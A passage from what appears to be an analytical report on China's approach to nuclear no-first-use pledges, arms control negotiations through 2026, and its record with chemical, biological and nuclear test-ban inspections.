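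The learning would happen largely through meetings. Since the mid-1980s, unofficial dialogues have trained young Chinese scholars and helped each side understand the other's doctrine. Some, known as Track 1.5 dialogues, bring officials together with academics. They have given officers of China's missile force a chance to watch international nuclear discussions before taking part in formal talks. The Pentagon stopped funding its Track 1.5 dialogues with China in 2019 because the official talks were making no progress.

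Wu doesn't expect conversation to be enough. He thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to accept a shared interest in reducing nuclear risks until they believe their forces could survive a first strike. He repeats his earlier call for the United States to show restraint and accept mutual vulnerability. Learning would then depend partly on the military balance, although the point of emphasizing learning was to look beyond that balance.

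In Gallagher's account, past progress came when Chinese leaders believed that the other nuclear powers were moving towards China's ideas, and those hopes were repeatedly disappointed. She doubts that it came from Chinese experts learning to think like Americans. According to Zhao's epilogue, contact with foreign nuclear thinking helped to persuade China to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also made launch on warning more attractive to some Chinese officers. China can therefore study the Cold War and adopt the superpowers' alert levels without adopting their inspections.

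## Why does China offer no-first-use pledges and decline negotiated nuclear limits?

When China announced its first nuclear test on 16 October 1964, the day it took place, the government promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no-first-use (NFU), and called for their complete prohibition. Rust (2025) points out in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* that, in the same statement, the government called the previous year's treaty against most nuclear tests a "big fraud" meant to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. China has since joined many treaties, but none that limits the size of its arsenal.

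### Sixty years of pledges

China's pledge is unusually strict. It applies "at any time and under any circumstances", so on paper China would not use nuclear weapons first even if it were losing a conventional war. China also promises never to use them against a country that has none. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all keep the option of using nuclear weapons first.

Since the 1990s, China has tried to get other nuclear-armed states to adopt its no-first-use pledge. The entries dated after 1964 come from a 2025 white paper by China's State Council Information Office.

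| Date | Pledge or proposal | Governments involved |
|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | No first use of nuclear weapons | China alone |
| January 1994 | Draft treaty on mutual no-first-use | China, writing to the other four recognised nuclear powers |
| 1994 | No first use against each other, and no strategic weapons aimed at each other | China and Russia |
| June 1998 | No nuclear weapons aimed at each other | China and the United States |
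| May 2000 | No nuclear weapons aimed at any state | All five |
| July 2024 | Working paper asking for a mutual no-first-use treaty, or at least a political statement | China, at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (P5). They have never concluded the mutual no-first-use treaty that China proposed. They did agree on de-targeting, which constrains them much less because a crew can reload target coordinates within minutes and satellites cannot detect which coordinates a missile's computer holds.

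A no-first-use pledge constrains some states much more than others. If China launched a nuclear first strike on the United States, it couldn't destroy the American submarines at sea, and the retaliation would be devastating. The pledge therefore gives up an option China would have little reason to use. The United States has told allies such as Japan and South Korea that it might use nuclear weapons to defend them, possibly even against a conventional attack. A mutual pledge would remove part of that protection without limiting China's conventional forces. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that critics call the Chinese proposal unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. Rust is more sympathetic, and thinks that serious American engagement with the idea, or a declaration that American nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack,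 would make it easier to reduce nuclear risks.

By contrast, a cap on warheads near present levels would mainly constrain China, because its arsenal is growing faster than the American or Russian one.

### The terms in the 2025 white paper

The white paper insists that nuclear transparency be voluntary, and says it should build trust between the major powers and allow for each country's security situation. The government calls its no-first-use policy "the most practical measure of transparency" and lists its publications as further evidence: two white papers on arms control since 1995, ten on national defence, and six reports on how it carries out the NPT. It has also reported its military spending to the United Nations every year since 2007, though a total budget reveals little about nuclear forces.

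In June 2026 a journalist asked China's defence ministry about claims that the country was expanding its nuclear arsenal. The spokesman, Chen Xi, gave no figure for the arsenal's size. He replied that China's no-first-use policy had always been "stable, consistent and predictable" and told others to stop "unfounded speculation" (Xinhua, *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable*, 2026).

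The white paper says that the countries with the largest arsenals must disarm first, making "drastic and substantive" cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It says the other nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". China therefore asks the United States and Russia to accept verified limits while it keeps its own openness voluntary. The weaker-side argument is one defence of this double standard, since a state with thousands of warheads can reveal more without becoming vulnerable.

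The condition is also vague, because the white paper doesn't say how large a cut would be enough. The American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 and has since fallen by 88%, yet Chinese officials still say the United States has to cut first. They can reply that the American stockpile remains far larger than China's, but without a stated threshold they could call any cut too small.

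China does support one treaty that would limit arsenals indirectly, a verifiable ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. It insists on negotiating the ban in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. That body decides by consensus and has failed for three decades to start work on the treaty, so supporting the ban has not yet required China to accept any limits. The other four recognised nuclear powers have declared that they no longer produce such material for weapons, but China has not.

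The white paper also shows little support for measures that reduce nuclear risk without cutting weapons, such as crisis hotlines. It says no such measure suits every nuclear power, and it calls it hypocritical to create crises while asking for ways to manage them. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) explains that Chinese officials have assumed their no-first-use promise already removes most of the danger from their side, so further measures would mainly expose the forces they need for retaliation. They would also rather prevent crises by improving relations with Washington than agree on rules for handling them.

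### Can outsiders check a no-first-use pledge?

If a treaty allows each side 1,550 deployed warheads, a state can break it in peacetime by deploying one more, and inspectors have some chance of finding out. A state can break a no-first-use pledge only by starting a nuclear war, so until then its restraint doesn't show whether it means the promise. China has never used a nuclear weapon, but neither have Russia, Britain or France, which make no such promise. Governments can also withdraw a pledge, as Russia did in 1993 when it dropped the no-first-use policy the Soviet Union had adopted in 1982.

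Defenders of the Chinese pledge point to how China operates its nuclear forces. A state that wants the option of a surprise attack needs warheads on missiles and crews on alert, but one that intends only to retaliate can store its warheads away from the missiles and accept a slower response, as China has long done. SIPRI estimates that only about 5% of China's warheads are deployed, compared with 48% of the American stockpile. Before a surprise attack, Chinese units would have to move hundreds of warheads from storage to the launchers and fit them, which foreign intelligence might notice.

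This is real evidence, but not proof. China could keep its warheads in storage for years, load them during a crisis and then fire first. The observations are also uncertain, because nobody outside China can see what is in the silos.

Early warning makes the evidence weaker still. Satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars can then track the warheads. A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach China, so China would have only minutes to decide if it wanted to fire before its own missiles were hit, a policy called launch on warning. Its warheads would already have to be on the missiles, with crews ready to launch. The white paper lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving. If China adopts launch on warning, the force it needs for retaliation will look much like one meant for a first strike.

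An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence would be lost. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state means its pledge. A sincere state has a 90% chance of keeping its warheads in storage, and an insincere state has a 30% chance. If the observer sees warheads in storage, confidence in the pledge should rise from 50% to 75%. Now suppose both kinds of state have early-warning systems and usually keep their missiles loaded, with a probability of 80% for the sincere state and 90% for the insincere one. Seeing loaded missiles would then lower the observer's confidence only from 50% to 47%.

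Launch on warning also makes the pledge less clear. If an enemy has already fired, China could launch before the first explosion and still say that it was not the first to use nuclear weapons. But the white paper says that China strikes "only after being attacked", and it doesn't explain whether an attack begins when the enemy's missiles take off or when they land. A false alarm would be worse, because a Chinese government that trusted it could break the pledge while believing it was keeping it. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had never happened.

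Submarines cause a related problem, because a missile submarine on patrol can retaliate only if its missiles carry warheads. A larger fleet at sea therefore means fewer warheads in storage. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a long-range missile into the Pacific. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the test pointed to a "significantly more survivable" force at sea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific* (2026). A government with submarines that an enemy can't find has less reason to launch on warning. Having more submarines at sea could make the pledge easier to keep, even though outsiders would lose one of the signs they rely on, which is that warheads are kept in storage.

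A state could make its no-first-use pledge easier to check by limiting how many warheads it puts on missiles and letting inspectors confirm the number. Inspectors did something similar under New START, counting the warheads on selected missiles while covers hid their design. For China, this would mean accepting a negotiated limit and showing foreigners which silos are loaded, which would let an attacker ignore the empty ones.

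### Invitations to negotiate, 2019–2026

During his first term, President Trump wanted China to join the United States and Russia in nuclear talks. Before a meeting with Russian negotiators in Vienna in June 2020, the American delegation put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said the next month that China would gladly take part if the United States was ready to come down to China's level. At the time, the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile to be in the low 200s, so the United States would have had to cut its own by more than 90%, and neither side can have expected the other to accept.

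The Biden administration tried bilateral talks with modest aims. In November 2023, American and Chinese officials met for what Beijing called consultations on arms control. The Americans asked for more openness about Chinese forces and for steps to reduce nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations reports that little came of the talks. According to Rust, the Americans hoped to manage competition, while the Chinese wanted the two countries to cooperate.

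China halted the talks in 2024, before a second round, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan (AsiaOne, *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test*, 2026). Beijing sees nuclear talks as part of the wider relationship, so it considers an arms sale a good reason to stop them. John Feng, Newsweek's China editor, argues in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (2026) that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to leave it, as a tactic to win changes in American policy. The suspension fits both explanations. They could be distinguished if the United States stopped selling arms to Taiwan and China still refused to talk about numbers, but no American government has tried that.

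The Trump administration let New START lapse in February 2026 while insisting on a new agreement that would include China. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), some lower-level contact continued, and during the year American and Chinese officials met quietly on the sidelines of international meetings to discuss the American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing.

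The NPT's review conference, held about every five years, ended in May without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. Delegates had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). China had proposed mutual no-first-use in its 2024 working paper for a preparatory meeting, and the conference ended without advancing that proposal.

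In October Trump said he was discussing denuclearisation with China and Russia. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied on 16 October that China's forces were on an entirely different scale from those of the United States and Russia. She said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026). On the same day China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the state with the largest arsenal should make drastic cuts, and then restated China's no-first-use policy, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

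### The Shenzhen declaration

Five weeks later, on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for the three leaders' first meeting. The full text of their statement, in the Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has a short preamble and four points. The first three deal with UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The fourth has two sentences about nuclear weapons, in which the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

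*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments published almost identical versions of the declaration, which differ mainly in the order of the leaders' names. None of the four points mentions a cap, a reduction, an inspection or a date. They also omit no-first-use, so Beijing didn't get the measure it prefers. The first of the two nuclear sentences repeats a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that all five recognised nuclear powers had endorsed in January 2022. Only the promise of a dialogue was new. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had exchanged their "strategic intentions" in person and that the three countries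 would stay in touch at working level.

There are some signs that China's position may be loosening. Xi's published remarks repeated the call to abolish nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association noticed that they left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would engage in arms control. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that he also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, which is in tension with the white paper's preference for preventing crises over managing them. But Xi, as host, may have left out the demand to be polite, and Mao Ning had repeated its substance only a month earlier.

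Trump also told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had said they would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If his account is accurate, China has privately put a number on "drastic and substantive" cuts, which it has never done publicly. If the 2,000 came from the military stockpile, the United States would still have about 1,700 warheads, almost three times China's estimated total. China would be accepting a freeze while well behind, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it will negotiate only after reaching parity. It would also have to let others verify the freeze, which Trump did not mention. He called the cut "a hard thing" to do. All of this is weak evidence, because it rests on his summary of a private exchange.

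Opinions of the summit depend on what people expected from it. An opinion article in Eurasia Review, *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, counts the dialogue as progress because the three governments had no common channel in February 2026. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, welcomed the words on nuclear war but said that much more than rhetoric was needed. The day before the meeting, Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, wrote that a one-day summit couldn't negotiate warhead numbers, but that the leaders could agree on principles and direct experts to start negotiating. The leaders agreed to talk but didn't announce any negotiations.

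### Launch notices and plutonium reports

China has made some exceptions to its preference for voluntary openness about intentions. Under an agreement with Russia, the two countries notify each other of ballistic missile and space launches. Russia's much larger nuclear arsenal and the two countries' border fighting in 1969 did not prevent this formal commitment. A launch notice poses little security risk, since it doesn't reveal where missiles would be hidden in wartime.

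China has no such agreement with the United States and decides each time whether to give notice. It gave notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, its first test of that kind since 1980. It also gave notice before the submarine test of July 2026, but New Zealand said China informed Pacific nations two hours before the launch, and an American official complained that Washington had received a few hours' notice and too little detail. The Chinese defence ministry nonetheless presented the warning as proof of the armed forces' openness, in the Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026).

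The State Department asked for a regular arrangement covering all intercontinental-range missile and space launches, and said the other four recognised nuclear powers had already made such commitments (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026, *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean*). Mao Ning accused Washington of double standards, since American submarines test missiles every year.

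Political trust explains this refusal better than fear of attack does. Regular notices would help American ships and aircraft get into position to measure Chinese missiles in flight, but China accepts the same disadvantage with Russia. China gives a friendly government a binding commitment and leaves itself free to decide what to tell a rival. Even so, two hours' notice is enough to prevent a false alarm, which is the main purpose of a notice.

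China used to send the International Atomic Energy Agency a yearly figure for its civilian plutonium, under guidelines that it and eight other countries agreed to in 1997, but it has not reported since 2017. No treaty required these reports, so China broke no legal commitment by stopping, and the case shows how easily a government can end voluntary transparency.

The weaker-side argument doesn't explain this well either, because a national total for civilian plutonium wouldn't help an attacker find targets. But the figure would help outsiders estimate how far the arsenal could grow, and China is building reactors and reprocessing plants that could produce much more plutonium. A government that wanted to keep open the option of a larger arsenal, or just to avoid questions about it, had a reason to stop reporting. The reports ended before satellites revealed the new silo fields, but nobody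 outside the government knows whether the decisions to stop reporting and to build the silos were connected.

In his October 2026 speech, Li criticised a non-nuclear country, recognisably Japan, for accumulating plutonium with no credible civilian use. Foreign governments can argue about the size of Japan's stock because Japan publishes the figure.

### A limit that would not constrain China

China's main public reason for refusing limits is that its arsenal is too small. Britain and France, whose arsenals are smaller still, have also been reluctant to join arms control talks outside the P5 process, for much the same reason. The argument is strongest against equal percentage cuts, which would preserve the American lead, or a freeze at present numbers.

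China's argument against negotiated limits would not work against every limit. New START allowed the United States and Russia 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis points out that China would be unlikely to exceed that number even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. The European Council on Foreign Relations therefore suggests that all three countries could voluntarily promise to stay below it. China would not have to give up any weapons and would have the same ceiling as the other two.

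If China rejected even this, the size of its arsenal could not be the reason. It might be unwilling to rule out future growth, or fear that accepting one limit would lead to demands for inspections and tighter limits. It might also distrust any arrangement that Washington wanted. If China accepted, the promise would be easier to check than its no-first-use pledge, because satellites could count much of the force, though not the hidden mobile missiles. The European Council on Foreign Relations warns, however, that a limit without formal verification could become unstable.

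## How has China treated inspection under the chemical and biological weapons treaties?

International inspectors have visited China's chemical plants for more than 25 years under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans its 193 members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. China ratified the treaty on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ and toxin weapons, has no inspectors, and China says it should have some.

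### How the chemical ban works

Weapons makers and ordinary industry use many of the same chemicals. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint-pen ink and mustard gas. So each member declares every year what its chemical plants do. The treaty ranks the most worrying chemicals in three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds those with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and Schedule 3 holds those that industry makes in bulk. Members also declare plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

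Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, then visit a selection of the declared sites. The OPCW (2025) gives these worldwide figures for 2024, from which the last column follows:

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18 |
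| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 8 |

Most visits are short, and inspectors took samples for analysis on only six of the 200. After 108 of the visits, they recommended that the member add information to its declarations. Such visits can confirm that a plant does what its government declared, but they can't reveal a plant that the government left out.

For that, the treaty has the challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection of any place under the other's control. The suspected government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Executive Council, a group of 41 member governments that oversees the OPCW, can stop the visit only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly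 outside the treaty. That takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. (The nuclear test ban reverses the rule, so that an inspection needs a vote in its favour.)

Managed access applies to these visits too. The accused government can offer the inspectors an alternative to full access, but it has to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

China accepted challenge inspections, the most intrusive part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but has never had to undergo one because no member has ever requested one.

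### China's 701 inspections

China's State Council Information Office says that China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other country, and that 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the total at 710 by March 2025. These are the Chinese government's own counts. The OPCW's annual report gives no running total for each country, but the worldwide figures offer a rough check.

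By the end of 2015 China had received 429 inspections, 100 of them concerning weapons that Japan abandoned there, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, a Chinese report on how the country carries out the treaty. That leaves at most 329 at industrial sites, so China needed at least 179 more over the next nine years for the industrial total to reach 508. Those 179 would be about 11% of the 1,682 industry inspections the OPCW carried out worldwide in that period. In its paper on industry verification, China (2023) reports receiving 75 industry inspections from 2018 to 2022, or 9% of the OPCW's total for those years. The shares are close enough to make the figure of 508 believable.

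China's share of inspections is much smaller than its share of the world's chemical plants, so a Chinese plant is less likely to be inspected than the average plant elsewhere. *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, China's report on its implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, puts the country's declared facilities at 1,347, or 26% of the world total. One reason for the gap is that the treaty limits each country to 20 inspections a year of Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants combined, and China received exactly 20 in 2016. China's record total of inspections is mostly a result of having the largest chemical industry, as the OPCW's then director-general, Arias (2019), said on a visit to China.

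China seems to have cooperated with inspectors. During the Covid-19 pandemic, by its own account, it opened five temporary points of entry for them, let them in on public holidays and arranged trips that covered sites in several provinces. It also compiled a free catalogue of about 9,000 chemicals, cross-checked with the OPCW, to help companies work out what they had to declare.

The 2023 paper also lists requests, most of which would mean fewer or more predictable inspections for China. China wants inspectors to make fewer visits to plants handling one group of Schedule 2 chemicals, which now has many commercial uses and accounts for 60–70% of declared Schedule 2 facilities. It asks for less "arbitrary discretion" in judging results and wants member governments to approve any temporary measures by the OPCW's staff. China is also worried about how ordinary chemical plants are chosen for inspection.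 As countries run out of plants that inspectors have never seen, visits will concentrate on the countries that still have some. China proposes treating plants last inspected long ago as new, which would spread the visits out again.

These requests have changed little in twenty years. China's *Position Paper* (2003) argued that a plant in a country with few plants might pose a higher risk than one in a country with many. China's *Position Paper* (2008) said that ordinary chemical plants posed the lowest risk and that any change in how inspectors choose them should require consensus. One would expect a country with a big chemical industry to bargain this way. China has bargained over the number of visits but has not disputed the duty to accept them.

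China does object when the OPCW goes beyond checking and assigns blame. In 2018 a majority of members set up a team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. *Statement by Ambassador Tan Jian, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (Tan, 2025) says that the team exceeds the treaty's mandate and that the OPCW should "keep to its technical nature". It adds that China pays over 20% of the organisation's budget.

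### The weapons Japan left behind

Japanese troops used chemical weapons in China during the Second World War and abandoned large stocks of them there when Japan lost. Leaks and accidental finds have since poisoned more than 2,000 people, by the Chinese government's count. China raised the problem in the chemical weapons treaty negotiations in February 1992 by submitting two papers, which are listed in *1992 Japan Special Weapons News*. The finished treaty requires a state that abandoned chemical weapons on another's territory to provide the money, experts and equipment to destroy them.

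China had declared 153,677 abandoned chemical weapons by the end of 2024, and Japan had destroyed about 77% of them. The OPCW checks the destruction using on-site inspectors, monitoring equipment and document reviews (OPCW, 2019). It carried out 13 of these inspections in China in 2024.

These inspections directly serve China's interests because they put pressure on Japan. Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports China's complaint that Japan has missed four deadlines, has cut its budget for the work by 22% this year and may miss a fifth deadline in 2027. In September 2026, envoys from the OPCW's Executive Council toured three of the sites at China's invitation, the seventh such visit, according to Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view*. In the speech where he told the OPCW to keep to technical matters,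 Tan also asked it to strengthen its monitoring of Japan.

Up to 193 of the 701 inspections, a little over a quarter, took place outside civilian industry, and many of those were checks on Japan's obligations. Those checks are poor evidence of how China would treat inspectors examining its own armed forces.

### The search of the *Yinhe*

In the summer of 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American diplomats recall in ADST (2018), an oral-history collection, that they first asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Chinese law forbade selling one of the chemicals abroad. When the ministry said it did, the American ambassador, Stapleton Roy, told Chinese officials about the ship.

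President Jiang Zemin told visiting members of Congress that the *Yinhe*'s cargo contained no banned chemicals, and China offered to have it checked in Dubai, The Independent reported. American warships and aircraft followed the ship around the Persian Gulf for nearly a month. Saudi officials finally searched it at the port of Dammam, with Chinese officials present and American experts advising. They found neither of the suspected chemicals, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), it was unclear when China first announced the result whether the searchers had opened all 600 or so containers or only the 24 to 26 thought to be going to Iran.

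China demanded a public apology and compensation, and accused Washington of acting as a "self-styled world cop", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Washington said it had acted in good faith and refused to apologise. An official magazine, *Outlook*, concluded that the US accusation came from the fixed ideas of "some Americans" and was not an isolated mistake, according to the South China Morning Post's *Washington told to learn from Yinhe*. The magazine urged the United States to treat China as a partner.

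Hua Di, a Chinese missile specialist then at Stanford, gave a different account. According to the Stanford University News Service, he said the Chinese had taken the chemicals off the ship before it sailed and assumed that Washington's informant would report the change. If he was right, the Americans had discovered a real sale and then searched for goods no longer on board. Nobody has publicly confirmed his version, and the Chinese government maintains that the accusation was false and that a stronger navy forced China to disprove it.

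The Chemical Weapons Convention had opened for signature that January but was not yet in force. Under its rules, Washington would have had to submit its grounds for suspicion to the OPCW, and international inspectors would have searched the ship. An American could have observed the search only if China agreed. The Executive Council would then have examined whether Washington had abused its right to request an inspection and should pay some of the cost.

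China has taken a particular interest in that last point. Its 2003 position paper describes challenge inspection as useful when "properly applied", and adds that governments which abuse it should bear "the political, legal and economic consequences". The apology and compensation that China demanded over the *Yinhe* in 1993 would be consequences of this kind, although the paper doesn't mention the incident.

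The case may also help explain why no government has ever used challenge inspection. A search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, and a guilty government may have had time to move the evidence.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

China joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can do little beyond asking for consultations or complaining to the UN Security Council, where China can veto any investigation of itself.

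From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. China took part throughout but was warier than the European governments, and wanted tight limits on visits to laboratories. It also pressed for fewer controls on the export of biological technology to developing countries. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said it would not support further work on that approach. American officials argued that the visits would fail to catch cheating and would expose biodefence research and drug companies' trade secrets. The United States, the strongest military power, was making an argument similar to China's about nuclear inspections.

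China has since come to support the protocol publicly. In its 2025 white paper, it calls for a legally binding protocol "with an effective verification mechanism". The paper doesn't specify how many visits China would accept, who would approve them or whether they would cover military laboratories. Negotiators disagreed about such questions in the 1990s.

Members reopened the subject in 2022 by setting up a working group whose mandate includes compliance and verification, according to the UNODA yearbook, a United Nations publication. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on two modest additions, a body to review scientific advances and another to promote cooperation, and no protocol has followed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (September 2026) still described the treaty as facing "a defining test". Khotcholava, in *Strengthening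 the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026), wants new measures to cover threats to agriculture and equipment too, which could give a future inspectorate more to check.

The United States accuses China of possible violations. The State Department has said for years in its compliance reports that China had an offensive biological weapons programme until at least the late 1980s, and that Washington can't tell whether China ever eliminated the programme. It has also raised concerns about Chinese military research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. CBW Magazine (2025), an Indian journal, summarises a similar charge, that some Chinese research may breach the biological weapons treaty's basic ban and that China's annual reports to other members leave out agents with military uses. China denies ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme.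 The American reports include little of the evidence behind them, and the treaty has no inspectors who could settle the matter.

China has so far risked little by supporting a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Members decide by consensus, and American opposition has been enough to block a protocol since 2001, so China can call for inspections every year and win approval from developing countries without expecting any inspectors to arrive. In 2022 it voted with Russia for a Security Council inquiry into American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, which would have examined American activities but none of China's.

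China's support for a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention could still be sincere, even if it requires little of China. China has held this position for two decades, and it already accepts inspections of its chemical industry. A protocol would also open American biodefence laboratories to inspection, and China has long said it wants to know more about them. In the meantime, China nominates experts and laboratories for the UN Secretary-General's investigations of alleged chemical or biological attacks.

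China could show how much access it would accept by inviting foreign experts to look at some of its biological facilities, as France and Germany have done without waiting for a treaty. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons ban with an AI-based verification system. Washington could test China's offer by following up with a serious proposal, which would force China to say what access it would give.

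### Covid-19 and the Wuhan laboratories

The search for the origin of Covid-19 is the closest there has been to a real test of Chinese openness about biology, although it was a health inquiry outside any arms control treaty. In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, called for an independent inquiry and suggested giving international health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. China denounced the idea and soon put heavy duties on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing.

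A team assembled by the World Health Organization (WHO) visited Wuhan in January and February 2021 and worked with Chinese scientists there. It spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies coronaviruses. Members of the team said they had asked for the raw records of 174 early COVID-19 patients and received only summaries. Liang Wannian, the head of the Chinese side, replied that the foreigners had been able to look at the data in Wuhan but Chinese law prevented them from taking some of it away. This resembles managed access, but the two sides had not agreed on rules beforehand and disagreed afterwards about what the visitors had seen.

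In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase of its study into the origins of Covid-19, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a Chinese vice-minister of health, rejected the plan as disrespectful to common sense and arrogant towards science. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group on the virus's origins reported that China had still not supplied hundreds of early virus sequences, details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the laboratories' work and safety. The Chinese government says it shared what it knew, and cites its release of the virus's complete genome.

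China's refusal to allow an audit is an awkward precedent for the biological protocol, because inspectors would need the kind of laboratory records that China withheld. The refusal doesn't show that the virus came from a laboratory, because a government that feared blame, lawsuits or embarrassment at home could have refused whatever the virus's origin.

### What made inspection acceptable

| Case | Rules agreed beforehand | Same rules for everyone | Who inspected | China's response |
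|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | Yes | Yes | OPCW | Accepted over 500 inspections |
| Japan's abandoned weapons | Yes | Yes, but the main duty falls on Japan | OPCW | Asked for stricter monitoring |
| *Yinhe*, 1993 | No | No | Saudi officials with American experts | Agreed under pressure, then demanded an apology |
| Covid-19 origins | No right of access | No | Team assembled by the WHO | Allowed one joint study, refused laboratory audits |

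The clearest difference between the cases is whether the same rules applied to every country. Chemical inspectors visit Jiangsu for the same reason they visit Texas or Bavaria, so a visit doesn't imply wrongdoing. The *Yinhe* search and the proposed audits in Wuhan, however, singled China out, and each arose from a suspicion that other governments had already voiced publicly.

The OPCW's multilateral status helps explain why China accepts its inspections, but the WHO is multilateral too. At the OPCW, China also has a seat on the body that supervises the inspectors, and written rules limit what they can do. Civilian sites are easier to open than missile bases, but that doesn't fully explain China's cooperation, since the *Yinhe* was a merchant ship and the Wuhan institute is officially civilian. Managed access made the chemical treaty safer to sign, although China has never had to rely on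 it in a challenge inspection.

China also risked little by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention and stood to benefit from it. It isn't among the eight countries that declared chemical weapons stockpiles to the OPCW, so inspectors would not be counting weapons it depended on for survival. The treaty bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out would have hurt China as a growing exporter. Joining also gave China a legal claim on Japan. It would be harder to persuade Beijing to accept an agreement that had equal rules but lacked these benefits, or one whose inspectors wanted to see military sites. Access to military sites matters for AI because some of the most important data centres may serve the armed forces as well as ordinary customers.

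## What did China concede on verification in the nuclear test ban?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would let foreign inspectors search a Chinese military site, the nuclear test ground at Lop Nur. It was the first major multilateral disarmament treaty that China helped negotiate from start to finish, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford's CISAC by the Chinese arms control specialist Zou Yunhua. China signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, but has never ratified it. The treaty is still not in force, so nobody has used the inspection rules that Chinese diplomats fought over.

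### How the checking works

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide monitoring network, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete.

| Type of station | Number planned | What the instruments pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground |
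| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
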